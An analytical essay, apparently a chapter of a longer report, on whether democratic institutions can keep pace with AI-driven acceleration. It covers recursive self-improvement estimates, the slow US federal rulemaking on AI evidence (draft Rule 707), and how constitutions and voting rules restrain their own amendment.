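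In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI that can replace human researchers will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. In that version, the first atomic bomb falls three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the actual negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

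The danger comes from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up and people don't. If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts and conversations, history would take the same course in less time. Asymmetric acceleration is equivalent to keeping technology at its old pace and slowing people down, so MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the same century with everyone awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, about a tenth of a normal waking day. People would have far less time to understand each invention before having to decide what to do about it.

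Fixed schedules make this worse. During the pandemic, a key US meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings may have been one reason. The rule can account for only about half of that delay, but if everything else moved ten times faster, a 15-day wait would hold up as much progress as a 150-day wait does now. The thought experiment about people who sleep for 22 hours a day leaves out that AI could read and summarise for them while they slept. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that AI advisers might help a lot, but expect human thinking and institutional schedules to remain a limit.

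Recent evidence on this kind of acceleration comes from AI research itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated whether AI contributes enough to AI research to keep progress accelerating if staff numbers and computing power stopped growing. They calculated that this would require each one-point rise in an index of AI capabilities to make the research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the figure at about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. The estimate is rough, and it doesn't rule out a century of progress in a decade, because AI companies keep adding computing power.

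Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI could become much better at improving AI without improving as quickly at other useful work. This matters for governments because a faster way of training models doesn't give a housing department anything new to deal with until somebody uses the models to build, sell or dispute something.

### Skipping procedure or losing authority

Van Kersbergen's *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy* describes a dilemma for democratic governments that fall behind. They can speed up by going around their own procedures, or keep the procedures and risk becoming irrelevant because they fail to solve problems in time. Either choice is likely to make people more disillusioned with democracy. Most research on governments under time pressure is about wars, financial crises and epidemics, but Van Kersbergen expects the dilemma to appear in ordinary policy too, wherever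 technology changes quickly.

US agencies have recently made both choices. DOGE cancelled the humanities grants within weeks, without the authority to do so. The Environmental Protection Agency spent years following every step to tighten its limit on fine particles, then changed its position under the next president. Neither case shows that AI or fast technological change forced the choice, because DOGE had no urgent problem to solve and the EPA was not regulating a new technology.

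Governments may have more options than these two. Congress still voted on the 2008 bank rescue, and passed it about two weeks after the Treasury proposed it. In the trial on default judgments, AI help made reviewers faster and more accurate but left the decisions to them. The trial was small, and Congress was responding to a financial panic, but both examples suggest that some procedures can go faster without losing their purpose.

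Van Kersbergen makes a similar objection to the economist Dani Rodrik's argument that a country can't have deep globalisation, national sovereignty and democracy all at once. Van Kersbergen replies that this exaggerates the conflict, because countries have found ways to cooperate. The dilemma between speed and procedure could be exaggerated too. Van Kersbergen's text is a proposal for a study of eight democracies, so it has no results that would settle the matter.

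Bullock and colleagues study the balance of power between a state and its citizens. They use a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which free societies survive in a "narrow corridor" where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to control the state. Bullock and colleagues ask what would happen if governments and private groups had artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that at least matches humans at every kind of decision.

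One danger is what Bullock and colleagues call a despotic Leviathan, a state that uses AGI to watch and control people in ways no human bureaucracy could afford. The opposite danger is an absent Leviathan. Companies, criminals or other private groups might become so capable with AGI that the state could no longer govern them, and people would stop seeing the state as legitimate. Bullock and colleagues look for both dangers in officials' individual decisions, the structure of agencies, and the ways voters influence government.

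A state can grow stronger in some areas while it grows weaker in others. A welfare agency might use AI to check every claimant's bank account each night, while a regulator in the same state can't keep up with a company that releases a new financial product every week. The state would then be overbearing towards poor people but barely noticeable to the company. An average measure of state power wouldn't show this, because the agency's gain and the regulator's weakness would cancel out.

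The evidence from 2025 and 2026 points weakly in each direction. DOGE needed only two employees and a chatbot to sort the humanities grants, while some German social courts struggled with a surge of cases that they largely blamed on AI. But a US court stopped the grant cancellations, and people use the German courts because they expect the state to obey the rulings. Both countries still seem to be inside the corridor, and neither case involved AGI.

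### Whether institutions will have time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society slowly enough to give institutions time to adapt. On this view, progress in the laboratory is a poor guide to how soon AI will affect governments.

Bullock and colleagues give several reasons why the use of AI usually lags behind what it can do. A system that works well in tests may fail on messy real cases. Organisations have to connect it to old software, train staff and sometimes change their rules, and the public may be slow to trust it with money or health. Bullock and colleagues still expect progress to accelerate later, so they treat slow adoption as postponing the problem.

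In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI had spread faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably under 10 percent did in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Reorganising a hospital around a chatbot takes more than having one, though, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about hospitals even if nearly everyone has a chatbot.

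The argument is weaker for procedures that rely on text. A person can start using a chatbot to write complaints in one evening, but an agency that wants AI to read them needs a budget, a contract, security approval and training. Slow adoption in government widens the gap between agencies and the people who write to them if those people adopt AI quickly.

Even so, the federal courts had a fair amount of warning. Self-represented cases rose gradually, and three years is long enough to ask for more staff, even with a slow budget process. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right about the pace in this case, but the courts didn't get more judges even though they had time to adapt.

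A slow response also isn't always dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that safeguards aren't necessarily inadequate just because AI systems change more often than people can assess and respond to the changes. Existing restrictions may already cover a change, or people may be able to delay using the new system until they are ready. A law against fraud, for example, applies to a fake invoice whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, so parliament doesn't need to amend the law for every new model. But a gap between the changes and the response can be unsafe from the beginning, even if it never widens.

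Sienicki and Sienicki worry when people repeatedly put important changes into use before anyone can assess or limit their effects. Their paper is conceptual and includes no measurements, but this pattern is a more useful warning sign than the age of a law. The Pentagon's 30-day rule for new AI models comes close to the pattern, because the memo containing the rule also treats testing as an obstacle. A regulator that must approve a product before it is sold is in a safer position, because the product can't reach the public until the regulator has finished, however long that takes. The drawback is that people wait longer for products that turn out to be good.

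An overall score can hide a failure in one critical area. A benefits agency might improve its average performance by halving the time it takes to answer letters and forecasting demand more accurately, yet leave its worst risk unchanged because nobody has the authority to stop a faulty program.

### What would count against each account

These accounts overlap, and supporters of any of them could cite a bad year for government as evidence. The accounts are easier to distinguish by the outcomes they rule out.

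| Account | Expected failure | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Huntington | New groups make demands that institutions can't absorb | Demand rises for years and institutions barely grow, but unrest and distrust don't increase |
| Van Kersbergen | Governments skip procedure or fail to solve problems | Several governments make ordinary policy much faster while keeping consultation and appeals, and the policies work |
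| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Major decisions arrive faster than people can think them through | AI does most research, but governments face major decisions no more often than before |
| Bullock and colleagues | The state becomes overbearing or irrelevant | The state and private groups both use very capable AI for years, and citizens can still challenge officials while officials can still enforce the law |
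| Narayanan and Kapoor | None soon, because AI spreads slowly | Surges repeatedly overwhelm offices within months of a new model's release |

Governments could test Van Kersbergen's dilemma soonest because the test doesn't require more powerful AI. A planning authority could introduce AI in half of its districts, keep the same hearings and appeal rights everywhere, and compare how long decisions took and how many survived an appeal. If the districts with AI were faster and their decisions held up at least as well on appeal, the dilemma would be less general than Van Kersbergen suggests. If they were faster only where officials had stopped reading objections, the result would support the dilemma.

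The narrow corridor is the hardest to test, because it allows a state to fail by becoming either overbearing or irrelevant, and almost any bad news fits one of the two. Researchers would have to predict which way a particular agency would go. As it automated, they could then track the share of its wrong decisions that people managed to overturn and the share of its lawful orders that companies obeyed. A fall in the first would suggest an overbearing state, and a fall in the second an irrelevant one. The second should be fairly easy to collect from enforcement records. Measuring the first would require someone outside the agency to recheck a random sample of its decisions, because appeals reveal only the mistakes that people chose to fight.

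## How an institution improves its own way of working

If a planning authority tried AI in half of its districts and kept whichever procedure worked better, it would have completed one cycle of self-improvement. AI companies run a much faster cycle on their own software, and AI now does part of the work. How far a government could do the same depends on which steps that work for software also work for law.

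### The loop in AI research

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that AI can help build better AI, which then helps build the next version. Cunningham and colleagues point out that people use the term very loosely. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own progress, as almost all technologies do, and others only to one that improves itself with no human help. Cunningham and colleagues' own test is whether progress would keep speeding up without more researchers or computing power, and it can be written as a formula.

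One measure of AI progress is algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises when a company needs less computing power to train an equally good model. Between 2019 and 2026, the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700. Suppose a 1 percent rise in *A* raises the amount of improvement made each year by *E* percent. The percentage growth of *A* then speeds up if *E* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

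For example, a company with an efficiency of 1 might add 0.5 in a year, a gain of 50 percent. Once its efficiency reaches 2, it has to add 1 in the next year to keep growing at 50 percent. Adding 1.5 would speed growth up to 75 percent, while adding 0.75 would slow it to 37.5 percent.

In the basic model, *E* has two parts:

*E* = *h* + *r* × *c*,

where *h* is the direct effect of past improvements on the next ones, *c* is how much more capable a model becomes when efficiency rises, and *r* is how much that extra capability adds to the yearly improvement. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *h* is well below 1, so companies need more and more research just to keep growing at the same rate. Better AI has to make up the difference, which means that *r* × *c* must be greater than 1 − *h*. Each improvement must make the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder.

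On the 2026 figures, the loop isn't quite strong enough to sustain the acceleration. The estimates imply that tripling efficiency raises a model's score on an index of AI capabilities by about 7 points. For the acceleration to continue, those 7 points would have to triple research effort. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since it released its first coding agent in February 2025. At that rate, 7 points would not quite double research effort.

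Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answers are probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models.

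Even a loop that passes the test may soon stall. Suppose training depends on two processes that each require 50 units of resources, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process to a tenth of its original requirement reduces the total from 100 to 55, but further improvements to it can't bring the total below 50, just as faster drafting can't shorten a comment period. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a program run faster. Checking whether a law has worked is rarely that easy.

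### Institutions that change themselves

Hart's rules of change are the legal starting point for this kind of self-improvement. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart imagined a community that had rules against violence, theft and deception but no way to change them deliberately. A custom could change only as people gradually adopted or abandoned it. Every modern state has rules of change, which solve this problem, but a legislature may still not know which rules are failing or whether the last change helped.

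Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse, was more interested in how organisations get better at improving. In *Toward High-Performance Organizations* (1992), he divided their activities into ordinary work (A), improving that work (B), and improving how they improve it (C). In a benefits office, deciding claims is A and rewriting the guidance on claims is B. Setting up a weekly audit to show whether new guidance has worked is C, because it makes later revisions faster and safer.

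C is the institutional equivalent of AI that speeds up AI research, and institutions can easily neglect it because it doesn't help anyone waiting for a decision today. The US agencies that couldn't tell GAO how long their procedural steps took had evidently done little of this work.

An organisation can also get very good at correcting errors without questioning the routine that produces them. In *Double Loop Learning in Organizations* (1977), the business scholar Chris Argyris called this single-loop learning and compared it to a thermostat, which turns on the heat when a room gets too cold but can't check whether it was set to the right temperature. Double-loop learning means also questioning the goals and assumptions behind the routine. Under Robodebt, the department was doing single-loop learning when it corrected individual debts that a tribunal had rejected, but it took more than another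 year to stop relying on income averaging alone.

Argyris described a company that lost more than $100 million on a product. Some employees had known for six years that it was failing, but their warnings didn't reach senior management. An AI model that read internal reports might have found the problem early. Finding it early would have made little difference, though, if managers discouraged people from passing on bad news. Robodebt started even though government lawyers had already warned officials about it.

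In *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (1998), the law professors Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel proposed a way to build this kind of questioning into government. A central body would set broad goals and let local bodies pursue them in their own ways, as long as they measured and shared their results. The central body would use the best results to raise the standard expected of everyone, then revise it as local bodies learned more. Courts would check that officials had considered what others had discovered.

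If 50 offices each tried a different letter to claimants, they could learn in a year what a single office trying one letter a year would take 50 years to learn. This is about as close as a government can get to running many versions of a program at once. But it works only if the offices all measure the same things. It also means that people in a district that tries a bad idea get worse treatment than their neighbours.

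### Software and law, stage by stage

The two loops have the same stages, but the work at each stage is very different.

| Stage | AI software | A law or public procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Find the fault | Automated tests and user reports | Complaints, audits and court cases, often over years |
| Propose a change | Researchers or AI agents write code | Officials draft a text and negotiate over it |
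| Test it | Run a copy that no customer uses | Run a pilot on real people, or publish a draft for comment |
| Adopt it | The company decides | Several bodies have to agree |
| Spread it | Copy the files | Train staff, change forms and tell the public |
| Reverse it | Restore the previous version | Repeal it, usually by the same procedure, and deal with people who relied on it |

The loops differ most in testing. A company can run a new version on thousands of old problems overnight and compare the answers. But people change their behaviour in response to a law. From 1696, England taxed houses by their number of windows, and some owners bricked up windows in response, so even a perfect count of the existing windows would have given the wrong revenue forecast. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns people followed under an old policy may not hold under a new one, because the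 old policy was one reason for those patterns.

A pilot does better because it includes real reactions, but people may react differently to a scheme they expect to end in six months. For instance, an employer won't redesign jobs around a temporary subsidy.

Adoption takes longer for law partly because people can't easily leave. A customer who dislikes a new version of a chatbot can switch to another company's, but someone who dislikes a new tax still has to pay it, so democracies seek agreement from more people before imposing one. Asking fewer people would speed up adoption, but it would also make the law less legitimate.

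A company can stop a software fault for everyone at once by restoring the previous version, although this won't recover personal data that the faulty one leaked. In government, repairing the harm can take years after the fault stops. Australia stopped relying on income averaging to calculate welfare debts in 2019, but its last compensation payments for the scheme, known as Robodebt, aren't due until 2028.

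### The courts' attempt to write rules for AI evidence

The US federal courts publish each step when they change their rules, so it is unusually easy to measure how long a change takes. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert witness must use reliable methods. The rule covers an expert who relies on AI, but it may not cover AI output that a party presents without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". The committee, made up mostly of judges and lawyers, has drafted a Rule 707 that would apply the same standard of reliability to such output.

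The committee had been studying AI for about three years by May 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) reports the committee's decision to start drafting. Most of the later dates come from *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the law firm Proskauer.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 8, 2024 | The committee agrees to draft rules on AI output and on deepfakes, which are convincing AI fakes |
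| May 2, 2025 | It votes 8–1 to publish Rule 707 for comment, with the Justice Department against |
| June 10, 2025 | The Standing Committee, which supervises it, approves publication |
| August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026 | The public comments on Rule 707 |
| May 7, 2026 | The committee revises the rule but doesn't send it forward |
| October 2026 | Date set for a symposium on whether the courts need either rule |

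After 545 days, the courts had a better draft rule on AI evidence but had not adopted it. Public comment took up about a third of that time and produced testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Commenters found real faults in the earlier draft. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad because it could cover far more than AI. The new draft covers only AI, normally requires an expert to explain how the system works, and requires the party using the evidence to warn the other side.

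The revised rule would have to go out for comment again, then win approval from the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference (which makes policy for the federal courts) and the Supreme Court. Congress could also block it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect in any form. New federal rules normally take effect on December 1, so by that estimate the rule would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, over six years after the committee began its research.

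AI could have saved very little of this time. One person can read 70 comments in a few days, and the committee already had several alternative drafts in May 2026. It meets only about twice a year, so a question that isn't settled at one meeting usually waits six months for the next. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues* (2025) reports that attendees at the November 2025 meeting said the government shutdown had also hindered their work.

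Some of the delay may have been wise. A few commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, and in a survey of federal judges, only fifteen said they had dealt with deepfakes. But many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said parties were already presenting AI results without an expert, especially in criminal cases. If they are right, a rule that takes effect in 2029 will probably come too late for someone convicted in 2027 on an unreliable AI match.

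To save time, the committee is drafting a deepfake rule to hold in reserve, because technology changes faster than rules can be made. Anyone who called a recording a deepfake would have to present some evidence, and the side using the recording would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. Writing the rule before anyone needs it is work at Engelbart's level C. But the time saved is limited unless the courts also publish the draft and collect comments in advance, since those steps and the later approvals take far longer than the writing.

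Both rules could still be dropped. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the business-backed legal group LCJ, confirms that the October symposium was to cover whether the rules are necessary at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, partly because of worries about the burden on lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI.

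A rule can also fail after years of work. In May 2026 the same committee voted 7–2, with the Justice Department in favour, for a rule making it harder to use defendants' past convictions against them. Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag* reports that the Judicial Conference's senior executive body then intervened and the department withdrew its support.

Other courts may soon provide the kind of evidence that Dorf and Sabel wanted governments to share. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the Canadian province's draft rules on AI evidence and deepfakes were due in November. If Ontario adopts them, US judges could see how they work in real trials before deciding on rules of their own.

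### Finding faults and testing repairs with AI

AI can help more at the start of the loop, where officials look for faults. Programmers call old shortcuts and outdated code that make each later change harder "technical debt". The legal equivalent is regulatory debt, which consists of outdated, duplicate or contradictory rules. An official who wants to change one rule has to work out which others depend on it, so the debt slows later reforms.

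Making rules easier to change doesn't necessarily reduce the debt. Scheuerman notes in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* that US state constitutions were easy to amend and accumulated detailed provisions on railways and trade, many of which soon became outdated. AI could have the same effect by making rules easier to draft, unless officials also used it to find rules they could remove.

In 2025, San Francisco's city attorney used an AI system from Stanford University to search the city's huge legal code for requirements that departments write reports. It found hundreds, and the city attorney proposed dropping or changing more than a third of them. Without AI, the search would have taken lawyers a very long time. But somebody still had to find out whether anyone used each report, and the city's legislators had to vote on the changes.

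Contradictions are harder to find than reports, because a reader has to compare rules with each other. A code with 10,000 provisions contains nearly 50 million pairs. If a model compared them all and wrongly flagged one pair in 10,000, it would produce about 5,000 false alarms. Lawyers spending half an hour on each would need 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A sensible search would first pick out provisions on the same subject. Some real contradictions are deliberate compromises, and removing them would reopen the political argument that produced them.

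The United Arab Emirates has announced a plan to automate more of the process of reviewing and amending laws. Its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that month that the government intended to link laws, court rulings and public services in one database. AI would track how laws affected the population and the economy, and regularly suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking 70 percent faster.

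The Emirates is not a democracy. Hereditary rulers hold power in its seven emirates, and the Federal National Council, only half of whose members are elected, advises on bills but can't pass laws. A government that needs few people's agreement can adopt a change quickly with or without AI, so reaching the 70 percent target wouldn't show that a democracy could do the same. The government could also have trouble finding faults in its laws. Criticising it can lead to prison, so its records are likely to leave out many of the complaints a model would need to detect that a law was hurting people.

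The monitoring part of the plan could still be useful to a democracy. Legislatures often pass a law and review it only after a scandal. A model that compared a law's results with its stated purpose every month could prompt a review much sooner. But the Emirates' plan would be a poor test of the idea unless outsiders could check which effects the system measured and which amendments it proposed.

Simulation could shorten the testing stage if simulated citizens reacted to a policy as real ones do. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions in their place. The model matched participants' answers 85 percent as well as the participants matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large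 Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the outcomes of 70 survey experiments. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. The predictions were less accurate for a separate set of very large studies, some of which measured what people did as well as what they said.

Both tests used models that are now more than two years old, and current ones may do better. A more serious limit is that models can imitate people's answers to a survey about a tax much more easily than the ways people find to avoid it. For example, it would have been hard to predict from a survey of owners' opinions on taxation that some would brick up their windows.

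For now, simulation looks most useful for rejecting weak ideas before a pilot. A city with 20 designs for a benefits letter and enough money to test four could pilot the three that a model ranked highest, plus one that it ranked low to check the rankings. The pilot would take as long as before but start with better candidates.

Forecasts are harder to check when a government uses them to choose between laws. If it forecasts the effects of five bills and passes one, nobody finds out whether the other four forecasts were right. A model's forecasts for a certain kind of bill could be too pessimistic for years, because they would keep legislators from passing one and seeing the results.

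### Constitutional change without amendment

When the official way of changing a rule is slow, people look for another. Scheuerman (2002) describes four ways that constitutions adapt: formal amendment, court rulings, ordinary legislation and executive action. The framers of the US Constitution made amendment slow so that the public would debate each change at length first, and as few as 13 of the 99 state legislative chambers can block a proposal. Scheuerman argues that people in a fast-changing society have less patience for such a slow process. President Franklin Roosevelt rejected an amendment to put the New Deal's welfare state on a firm legal footing, saying, "We can no longer afford the luxury of twenty-year lags."

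The constitution then changes anyway, when judges reinterpret it or presidents stretch their powers. Speed therefore makes change more likely to come through the routes that give the public the least say.

Defenders of a flexible constitution reply that its main principles, such as the ban on cruel and unusual punishment, are too general to go out of date. Scheuerman answers that judges still have to decide what these principles mean in each new situation. The faster technology changes, the more often they have to do this, and at some point a new interpretation amounts to a new rule that nobody voted for.

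Scheuerman may put too much weight on speed. The states ratified the 26th Amendment in 100 days, so amendment can be quick when people agree. Most proposed amendments fail because they lack enough support, and that would also be true in a society that hardly changed. But the two explanations are compatible, because lack of agreement blocks amendments and rapid change gives judges and presidents more reasons not to wait for them.

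An agency that uses a language model to handle claims can change how it treats thousands of them in an afternoon by rewriting the model's instructions, without any change to the statute or the agency's published guidance. The change may be a harmless correction, or it may narrow a right that the legislature granted, and people outside the agency can't tell which unless they can see the instructions. AI will tend to speed up informal changes like this more than formal ones, because it saves the most time where few people have to agree.

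### Whether institutions can improve themselves rapidly

Institutions can literally improve themselves, since the people inside them find faults and change the rules. The claim that this improvement accelerates is much stronger. For it to accelerate by the test used for AI research, each reform would have to make the next one easier by more than the remaining problems got harder.

The federal evidence rules show how one reform can make later ones harder. In 2023, the federal courts amended Rule 702 to spell out how strongly a party must prove that expert evidence is reliable. When the rules committee considered AI, it decided to start on a separate rule rather than amend Rule 702 again, partly because the 2023 change was so recent. Some people also argued that every later amendment would now have to spell out the standard of proof.

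In May 2026 the committee proposed to state the standard once, in Rule 104(a), for nearly all questions about whether evidence is admissible. The proposal still has to go through public comment and all the later approvals. If the courts adopt it, drafters of later rules won't have to address the standard each time, which would be a small example of one improvement making the next easier.

Most institutions also have no agreed measure of improvement. AI researchers can measure how much computing power a model needs. A government could count the regulations it repeals, as the team behind SweetREX wanted to, but a rule that some people consider useless may protect others from unsafe housing. A loop that got better at repealing rules every month would be improving only by the standards of people who wanted fewer rules. Choosing the goal requires double-loop learning and, in a democracy, a political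 decision.

The phrase "rapid self-improvement" is closest to literally true for offices that make many similar decisions under a settled goal. A benefits agency with a weekly audit could find a confusing question on a form, test a new version in some offices and adopt it everywhere within a few months. AI could help with each step, and the agency wouldn't need a new law. The phrase is mostly a metaphor for statutes, because legislators have to agree again each time, and agreeing on one bill doesn't make the next much easier. It is even more misleading for constitutions, because the fast changes to them are usually informal.

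Nobody seems to have measured how strong such a loop is in a government. An agency could begin by recording the time from discovering each fault to having a working repair, and how often a repair causes a new fault. If the times kept falling over several years with the same staff and budget, and the new faults didn't increase, the agency would be getting better at improving itself. If the times fell because it had stopped testing its repairs, the new faults should eventually show up in its audits.

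## Limits on an institution that can rewrite its own rules

An agency that measures its own improvement can also change what it measures. Suppose a benefits office promises to stop automated decisions whenever a weekly audit finds errors in more than 8 percent of cases. If its managers can raise the limit to 12 percent after a bad week, the promise protects claimants only as long as the managers want it to. Parliaments have the same problem on a larger scale, because they can often change the rules that restrain them, including the rules for changing rules. Constitutions are the longest record of attempts to solve this problem.

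### Amendment clauses that amend themselves

In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, the philosopher Suber asks whether a constitution's amendment clause can be used on itself. Suppose the clause requires a two-thirds vote of parliament, and parliament uses it to raise the requirement to three-quarters. The new clause gets all its authority from the old one but contradicts it, because an amendment with 70 percent support is valid under the old clause and void under the new one. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that an amendment clause can't lawfully change itself, because in logic a consistent premise can't lead to a conclusion that contradicts it.

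US states have amended their own amendment clauses. Suber, building on Hart's account of law, argues that a new clause is valid if officials and citizens treat it as law, even if it contradicts the old clause that authorized it. If legal validity worked like logical deduction, Suber thinks the new clause would have to follow from the old one, so applying the two clauses at different times would not resolve the contradiction.

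Logic therefore won't protect a constitution from its own amendment clause. A ban on amending a rule works only if people respect it, and its wording also matters. Suber's chapter *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* gives the example "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended." Without the words "nor this sentence", a parliament could repeal the ban first and then change rule R. Suber's game Nomic, in which players take turns changing the rules, allows this kind of two-step change. Players can't amend its "immutable" rules directly, but they can vote unanimously to make one mutable and amend it later.

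### Voting rules that survive their own use

The economists Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, studied which voting rules would last if people could use them to pick a different rule. In their model, a rule is a threshold *s*, the number of votes needed to change the status quo. It is self-stable if, for every other threshold *s*′,

number of voters who prefer *s*′ to *s* < *s*.

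In a committee of five with a voting threshold of 3, three members who prefer a threshold of 4 can vote together to raise it. If the other two want to return to 3, they now need four votes and have only two. The threshold of 4 is therefore self-stable, unlike the threshold of 3, which was voted out under its own rule.

In the model, such preferences arise because members want the threshold that makes them most likely to get their way. They don't yet know what they will think of future proposals, but each has a known chance of favouring change. The chances in the table produce the preferences of the committee described above.

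| Members | Chance of favouring a change | Preferred threshold | Chance of getting their way at 3 | Chance of getting their way at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 50% | 4 | 67.8% | 68.0% |
| One | 62.5% | 3 | 71.7% | 60.5% |
| One | 81.25% | 2 | 71.7% | 46.5% |

Raising the threshold gives three members 0.2 percentage points each, while the other two lose 11 and 25 points. A self-stable rule can therefore be much worse for the group as a whole. Barbera and Jackson say they want to explain which rules survive, not which are best. In their model, people will change a rule for any advantage, however small, but real committee members might not bother for 0.2 points.

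Some committees have no self-stable rule. If the last two members' chances of favouring change are 37.5 and 18.75 percent instead, the five preferred thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. When the threshold is 3, the three members who prefer 2 have enough votes to lower it. Two votes are then enough to change the threshold, so the two more cautious members raise it back to 3, and the cycle repeats.

A separate, higher threshold for changing the rule can stop this. If the committee needs three votes for ordinary decisions but four to change that requirement, no group of three can change it. Barbera and Jackson prove that this combination is self-stable for any five voters in their model. For larger groups, majority rule is always self-stable if changing it takes unanimity, but a two-thirds requirement may be too low. In one of their examples, 11 of 16 voters nearly always favour change, and all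 11 want a threshold below a majority. They are more than two-thirds of the group, so they can adopt one.

The higher threshold also has to apply to any vote on lowering it. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed two-thirds of the vote, but a ballot measure could change that requirement by a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55 percent and passed with 53.4 percent, which wouldn't have been enough to pass a bond under either the old or the new rule. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board has a similar power over the department's own safeguards for military AI.

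### Good reforms that lead to unwelcome ones

Voters in this model choose a rule without considering what people will do with it next. In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012) assume that groups look further ahead. In one of their examples, an elite rules an absolute monarchy. A constitutional monarchy would make both the elite and the middle class better off, because the middle class would feel safe enough to invest. But it would give the middle class the power to introduce full democracy, which the elite likes least. An elite that cares enough about the future therefore keeps absolute rule.

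Some invented numbers show why timing is important. Suppose the elite gets 10 a year under absolute rule, 12 under a constitutional monarchy and 5 under democracy. Over ten years, absolute rule gives it 100. If it adopts a constitutional monarchy and democracy follows a year later, it gets only 12 + 9 × 5 = 57. The reform would leave it better off only if democracy took at least eight years to arrive, which would give it 8 × 12 + 2 × 5 = 106.

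If AI speeds up later rule changes, groups could become less willing to agree to the first one. A ministry might accept an outside auditor who only published the ministry's error rates, but refuse if it expected the auditor to gain the power to stop its programmes within a year. A rule blocking the next change could make the first one acceptable. But governments often misjudge what a reform will lead to, so some will agree to changes that the theory predicts they would refuse.

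### Four ways to restrain a majority

Supermajority requirements are meant to force a government to win over some of its opponents, but they fail when one party holds enough seats by itself. An electoral system can give a party two-thirds of the seats for little more than half the votes.

Some countries make parliament wait for an election before it can change the constitution. Finland's parliament normally approves an amendment by a simple majority, and the parliament chosen at the next election must then pass it by two-thirds. The sitting parliament can pass the amendment by two-thirds without waiting if it first declares it urgent by five-sixths of the votes cast. The delay gives voters a chance to remove the people who proposed the change. It works less well if those people can also rewrite the electoral law before the election.

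Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, forbids amendments that affect the principles of human dignity and democracy, the division of the country into states, or the states' role in lawmaking. Germans had seen what an amendment procedure could permit in March 1933, when the Reichstag gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws that departed from the constitution. The vote met the two-thirds requirement for amendments, with Communist deputies arrested or in hiding. Most German constitutional lawyers think Article 79(3) implicitly protects itself too, although it doesn't mention itself, and this would rule out Suber's two-step repeal. Article 146 still allows the German people to replace the Basic Law with a new constitution by free decision.

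In India, judges created a similar limit themselves. The Supreme Court ruled 7–6 in *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973) that parliament may amend any part of the constitution but may not destroy its "basic structure". In 1975 another court cancelled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election for breaking electoral law. During the state of emergency that followed, parliament and the state legislatures took four days to pass an amendment with a clause that put the prime minister's election beyond judicial review. The Supreme Court used the basic structure doctrine to strike down that clause, though it upheld Gandhi's election under ordinary laws that parliament had changed retroactively.

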